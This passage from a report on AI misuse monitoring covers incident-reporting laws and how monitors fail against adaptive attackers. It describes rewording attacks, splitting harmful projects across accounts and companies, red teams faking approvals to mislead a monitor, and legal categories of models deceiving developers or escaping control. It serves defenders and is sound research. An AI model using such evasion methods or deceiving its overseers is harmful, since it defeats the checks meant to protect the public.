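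Such a duty has a precedent in California, which has expected therapists since a 1976 ruling to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only a transcript, which might be a novelist's draft or an angry person's exaggeration.

OpenAI argues for restraint because unannounced police visits can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns. Even a low error rate would lead to many such visits. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a shooting. If the provider reports eight of the ten and wrongly reports only one in 100,000 of the others, the police will visit about 1,000 people who weren't planning anything. Some of those people will be in a mental health crisis, when an armed visit can be dangerous. Others will stop talking about violent thoughts,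 including people the chatbot might have persuaded to get help. In countries that punish dissent, a provider that routinely reports speech could get its users imprisoned for their opinions.

Deciding whether to report a user to the police is easier if the provider looks for signs that the user may act, not just for violent language. A named target, access to a weapon, or repeated questions about a building's layout justify a report even if no date is known. If a violent fantasy includes none of these, the provider should look more closely at the account and perhaps talk to the user and direct them to a crisis service. The provider should send the police only what they need to assess the threat, not the user's entire history.

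### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
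- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

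Neither the flagged account nor the Tumbler Ridge attack would meet that definition. The attacker used guns, killed eight people and injured about 25. The chikungunya project wouldn't qualify because it had caused no harm. Reporting is therefore voluntary for most of what companies' monitors find.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Delays in reviewing alerts can therefore create legal problems. If an alert about a qualifying incident waits nine weeks for a reviewer, the company may argue that it discovered the incident only when someone read the alert, and a regulator may disagree. The system should record when it raised each alert, when a person first opened it and when the reviewer confirmed it. It should also put alerts that might involve a reportable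 incident at the front of the queue.

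## Testing the system against attackers who adapt

Suppose a provider runs its monitor over 500 attacks it recorded last year, and the monitor catches 450. Recall on that collection is 90%, but it will probably be lower on future attacks. The collection contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and the attackers had never faced this monitor. An attacker who loses an account changes something and tries again, so later attempts resemble the collection less and less.

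In Azarafrooz's benchmark, a model learned to reword attacks by practising only against a monitor that read one session at a time. Its rewording weakened a second monitor, which read the complete log, almost as much. Keeping a monitor secret may therefore give little protection if attackers can practise on a similar one, although both monitors ran on the same model, which probably explains some of the effect. Some attacks are hard to hide, since the rewording failed for 23 of the 113 sessions it was used to disguise.

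### A limit on query matching

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a defence based on matching queries can't catch more attacks without limit while sparing honest users. The proof covers systems like Blacklight, which flag an input if its fingerprint is too close to a stored one. It uses these terms:

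- The detection rate *a* is the chance that the system flags a variant that an attacker has made by adding a random change δ to an earlier input.
- The false positive rate *f* is the chance that it flags an honest input for being close to another honest one.
- The threshold τ is the largest distance between two fingerprints that still counts as a match.
- M is the average distance between two honest inputs.
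- K₁ and K₂ describe how well fingerprints preserve distance. If two inputs are a distance x apart, their fingerprints are at least K₁x and at most K₂x apart.

Writing ‖δ‖ for the size of the attacker's change, the limit is

a ≤ Pr[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (K₂/K₁) · M/(1 − f) ]

The argument has five steps.

1. If two honest inputs are at most τ/K₂ apart, their fingerprints are at most τ apart, so the system flags them.
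2. To keep the false positive rate at f, a share of at least 1 − f of honest pairs must therefore be further apart than τ/K₂.
3. The average distance limits how many pairs can be that far apart. If the average is 10, for example, at most half of the pairs can be 20 or more apart. In general, 1 − f can't exceed M·K₂/τ, so τ can't exceed K₂·M/(1 − f).
4. A variant that is more than τ/K₁ from the original always escapes, because its fingerprint is more than τ away.
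5. Putting the largest possible τ from step 3 into step 4 gives the limit.

A lower false positive rate lowers the maximum detection rate. In tests on up to a million images, the fingerprints used by Blacklight and PIHA caught more variants only by flagging more legitimate images. Attackers who make larger changes to an image also escape detection more often, but they get a poorer estimate of how the classifier works.

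The formula is too loose for choosing a threshold. If M is 10 and K₁ equals K₂, reducing f from 1% to 0.1% only lowers the largest change the system could catch from 10.10 to 10.01. This upper limit doesn't measure how far below it a real system falls. Adaptive attacks later defeated several image defences.

Its assumptions also mostly fail for text. The proof treats inputs as points in a continuous space, but adding the single word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning. It assumes that similar inputs have similar fingerprints and different inputs have different ones, although two prompts with the same meaning may share no words. It also assumes that an attacker makes random changes around one original, but a person can ask for the same thing in entirely different words. Its toy version assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly, while thousands of customers may use the same template.

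The ordinary trade-off of any alert threshold still applies to text, so the provider needs better evidence to improve both rates at once.

### Activity spread over accounts

Suppose a monitor raises an alert when one account sends 50 near-duplicates. If an attacker spreads 1,000 near-duplicates evenly across 40 accounts, each account sends only 25 and the monitor raises no alert. If the monitor instead counts near-duplicates in a store shared across accounts, it reaches the threshold at the fiftieth.

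The shared store also counts honest people together when they send the same input, such as 60 students who each ask the same homework question once. Requiring a second link between accounts, such as a shared payment card, would avoid flagging them but miss groups with no visible link. The provider also has to compare every customer's fingerprints with everyone else's, including those of businesses that asked for separate storage.

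Even with a shared store, defenders can't easily recognise a project split into dissimilar pieces. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out the best any defender could do when it can't link the accounts. Their ideal defender has every request, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each answer provides, but it doesn't know which answers end up with the same person. The log would look the same whether three requests from three accounts came from one attacker or three strangers.

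For example, suppose a harmful project needs three pieces of code, which honest customers also request 10, 20 and 40 times. The cheapest way to stop the project for certain is to refuse everyone who asks for the rarest piece, including ten honest customers. A defender who can afford an average of one wrong refusal per attack can do this one time in ten, so 90% of attacks succeed. For a single attempt at one project,

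attack success = 1 − B/D

where B is the average number of honest requests refused per attack and D is the number the defender must refuse to be certain of stopping it, here ten.

This assumes that honest requests come from accounts as unfamiliar as the attacker's. If they come from customers the provider already knows, the provider can refuse only newcomers. In the researchers' data, that reduced the share of honest requests the provider had to refuse from 17.54% to about 0.8%. But retries removed most of the benefit. With wrong refusals capped at 1%, attack success rose from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

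Monitoring after the fact avoids part of this problem, because attackers don't learn immediately what was detected. But reviewers can't tell from the log alone whether three accounts belong to one person. They need other evidence, such as verified identities, payment records or tips. Stricter identity checks would supply some of it, but would exclude people without the right documents and give the provider more personal data to protect.

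### Slow projects and unfamiliar patterns

Keeping fingerprints or checklist ticks for longer than the text helps detect slow projects, but harmless coincidences also accumulate. An honest user whose account produces two chance matches a month would reach an alert threshold of 20 after ten months. The provider could set higher thresholds for busier accounts, but this would make misuse of a large customer's account harder to detect.

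A checklist like the one in *Magnet* can't include patterns that nobody has described. Clustering can reveal some of them, and the provider can then search its older records for them. Reviewing random accounts would find very little, because misuse is so rare, and would expose many innocent people's conversations.

Software could screen a random sample of accounts first and pass on only what looks unusual. False alarms would then more often affect people with unusual jobs, hobbies or languages.

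### Work that the provider never sees

Someone might get three of a project's five pieces from one company's model and the remaining two from another's. If each company's monitor needs four pieces to raise an alert, neither will raise one. Isak and Dressman expect attacks that use several companies' models to succeed more often than the ones they tested.

Companies could pool fingerprints or checklist ticks, but each would then receive information about the others' customers. Matching keyed fingerprints would also require a shared key, which a dishonest employee at any of the companies could potentially use to test guesses about everyone's customers. Sharing only confirmed cases, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, exposes far fewer people. This helps once one company has noticed misuse, but it can't reveal a project that looks harmless to each of them.

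When an attacker runs a downloadable model on their own computers, no provider has a log, and the model may be good enough that the attacker doesn't need a monitored one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this with difficult biology questions in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. The downloadable model Qwen3-235B answered 73% correctly by itself, and GPT-5's help with pieces of the questions didn't improve its score. The same kind of help raised Llama-3.1-405B's score from 34% to 71%, partly because that model refused some questions when asked directly.

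These were multiple-choice questions, which are easier than carrying out a project. But downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so a project may depend on a monitored service for only a short time. During that time, the provider can look for requests for help that weaker models can't give. These requests often resemble ordinary expert questions, so many of the people wrongly flagged would be experts.

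Beyond that, the remedies lie outside monitoring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) mentions making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Such work costs money but doesn't require reading anyone's prompts.

### Benchmarks for monitors with memory

Many safety benchmarks can't measure covert misuse. Some of their questions are so easy that an attacker wouldn't need a strong model, and others are so mild that a strong model answers them directly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write several thousand dangerous questions. They kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions passed all the tests.

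The researchers first judged prompts one at a time with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text. It rated a random harmful prompt as more likely to be unsafe than a random harmless one 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% for questions split into pieces, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

They then gave the monitor a compressed memory of up to 30 suspicious prompts per user. This raised the score for split questions from 71% to 86% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the trained Llama Guard, so memory helped the stronger model more.

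The next table shows precision when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the split-question attacks.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision, each prompt judged alone | Precision with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 17.4% |

Memory keeps precision from collapsing as harmful prompts become rarer, but more than four in five flags are still wrong. The two columns may not be strictly comparable, since one method judges prompts and the other judges users. The paper also lists "false positive rates" of over 80% for the monitor with memory. These are 100% minus the precision, so they give the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest users flagged.

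The 2026 monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues combined evidence from different accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one, it caught 85% of campaigns while flagging 4.3% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory had to flag 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. The red team testing the 2026 monitor could see its suspicion scores and how it had grouped their requests. It still caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead the monitor itself, for example with faked approvals.

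Sun and colleagues set a harder test, using 91 harmful programming tasks built from 365 pieces and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had one attempt at each piece.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Matched harmless requests refused |
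|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition, separate records for accounts it can't link | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, and knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

Recognizing the pieces more accurately therefore wouldn't solve the problem without better evidence of who is collecting them. Some simple detectors did well in an easier version of the test but failed after one retry. Against a word-based classifier, 8.75% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 98.75% at the second.

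These figures aren't forecasts for a real service, because the tasks and harmless requests were artificial and the attackers could always get new accounts that the service couldn't link. The practical monitors were also adaptations of published designs, including the one by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, which refused almost nothing at the threshold chosen for it. The benchmark tested refusals in real time, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks a human investigator could have reconstructed later.

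### A test plan

A provider should begin by planting test cases and following each one through to human review. Testers can use ordinary accounts to attempt security exercises on machines built for the purpose, so there are no real victims. They should vary the pace, the number of accounts and the type of customer, including customers who store their own logs. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, but someone outside the review team needs a list to prevent testers from being reported to the police.

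The following numbers are invented.

| Stage | Planted cases left |
|---|---|
| Start | 100 |
| The records still exist when the analysis runs | 96 |
| The system links the right sessions | 70 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 56 |
| A reviewer opens the case | 50 |
| The reviewer recognises the misuse | 45 |

A test of the detector alone, using correctly linked sessions, would show a recall of 80% (56 of 70). The whole system catches 45%, though with only 100 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. Each stage misses some of the cases that reach it, so the provider needs to know where the losses occur. Here, better linking would improve recall the most.

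Planted cases follow a script, so the provider also needs a red team that changes its methods. Clymer and colleagues propose telling red-team members whenever the provider would have banned them, and adding the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second team would measure that time by trying to get past the identity checks. If a tester works for 20 hours and would have lost four accounts, and each replacement takes three hours, the attack takes 32 hours. The total time is more informative than a success rate, because almost any defence fails against someone with unlimited time.

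After-the-fact monitoring gives real attackers slower and vaguer feedback than testers get here, so the test is deliberately severe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red teams similar advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. It also advises keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, because otherwise the two groups may share blind spots. The provider should pay testers for getting past the monitor as well as the filters, or they may ignore the monitor.

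The same test needs honest heavy users as controls, including security firms, toxicologists, classes working on one exercise, and developers who rerun the same prompts all day. Some of their requests should match the attackers' in content. Sun and colleagues suggest dividing the share of attack requests that a defence stops by the share of matched harmless requests it stops. A ratio of 1 means the defence doesn't distinguish between the two, however many attacks it stops. None of the practical monitors that stayed within both limits scored measurably above 1 in the main test.

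Harmless control requests can also make a detector look better than it is. In that study, the controls all began with the same 162 characters, which the attack requests lacked. Several detectors told the two groups apart almost perfectly, but did about as well as guessing once the researchers deleted that opening. A provider should check its own test data for such clues, for example by training a simple classifier to separate attacks from controls and seeing which words it relies on.

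The provider should repeat the tests after each change to the model, the filters, the fingerprints or the retention window. A fixed set of old cases shows whether a change has broken something, and new attacks show whether the monitor still works against attackers who adapt. Each round should also include legitimate use as a control. In the exercise by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false alarms, which a test with attacks alone would have missed.

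Attackers adapt even when the provider changes nothing, so Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue for as long as the model is in use. They propose fixing a dangerous weakness, or restricting access, within a month. In their example simulation, risk passes the acceptable limit three months after somebody finds a way around all the safeguards, which leaves enough time to respond. A month is too long for harms that take only days, and they don't solve that problem.

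The provider can publish recall at each stage, false positives per account, the number of test cases, and the margins of error. Following Sun and colleagues, it should also say how it groups requests, what evidence ties them to one actor, and how results change after retries or with new accounts. The public report should omit exact thresholds, the monitor's instructions, and any attack that still works. An outside auditor can check those in confidence. The provider can describe an attack in general terms once it has fixed the weakness and searched its records for earlier uses of it.
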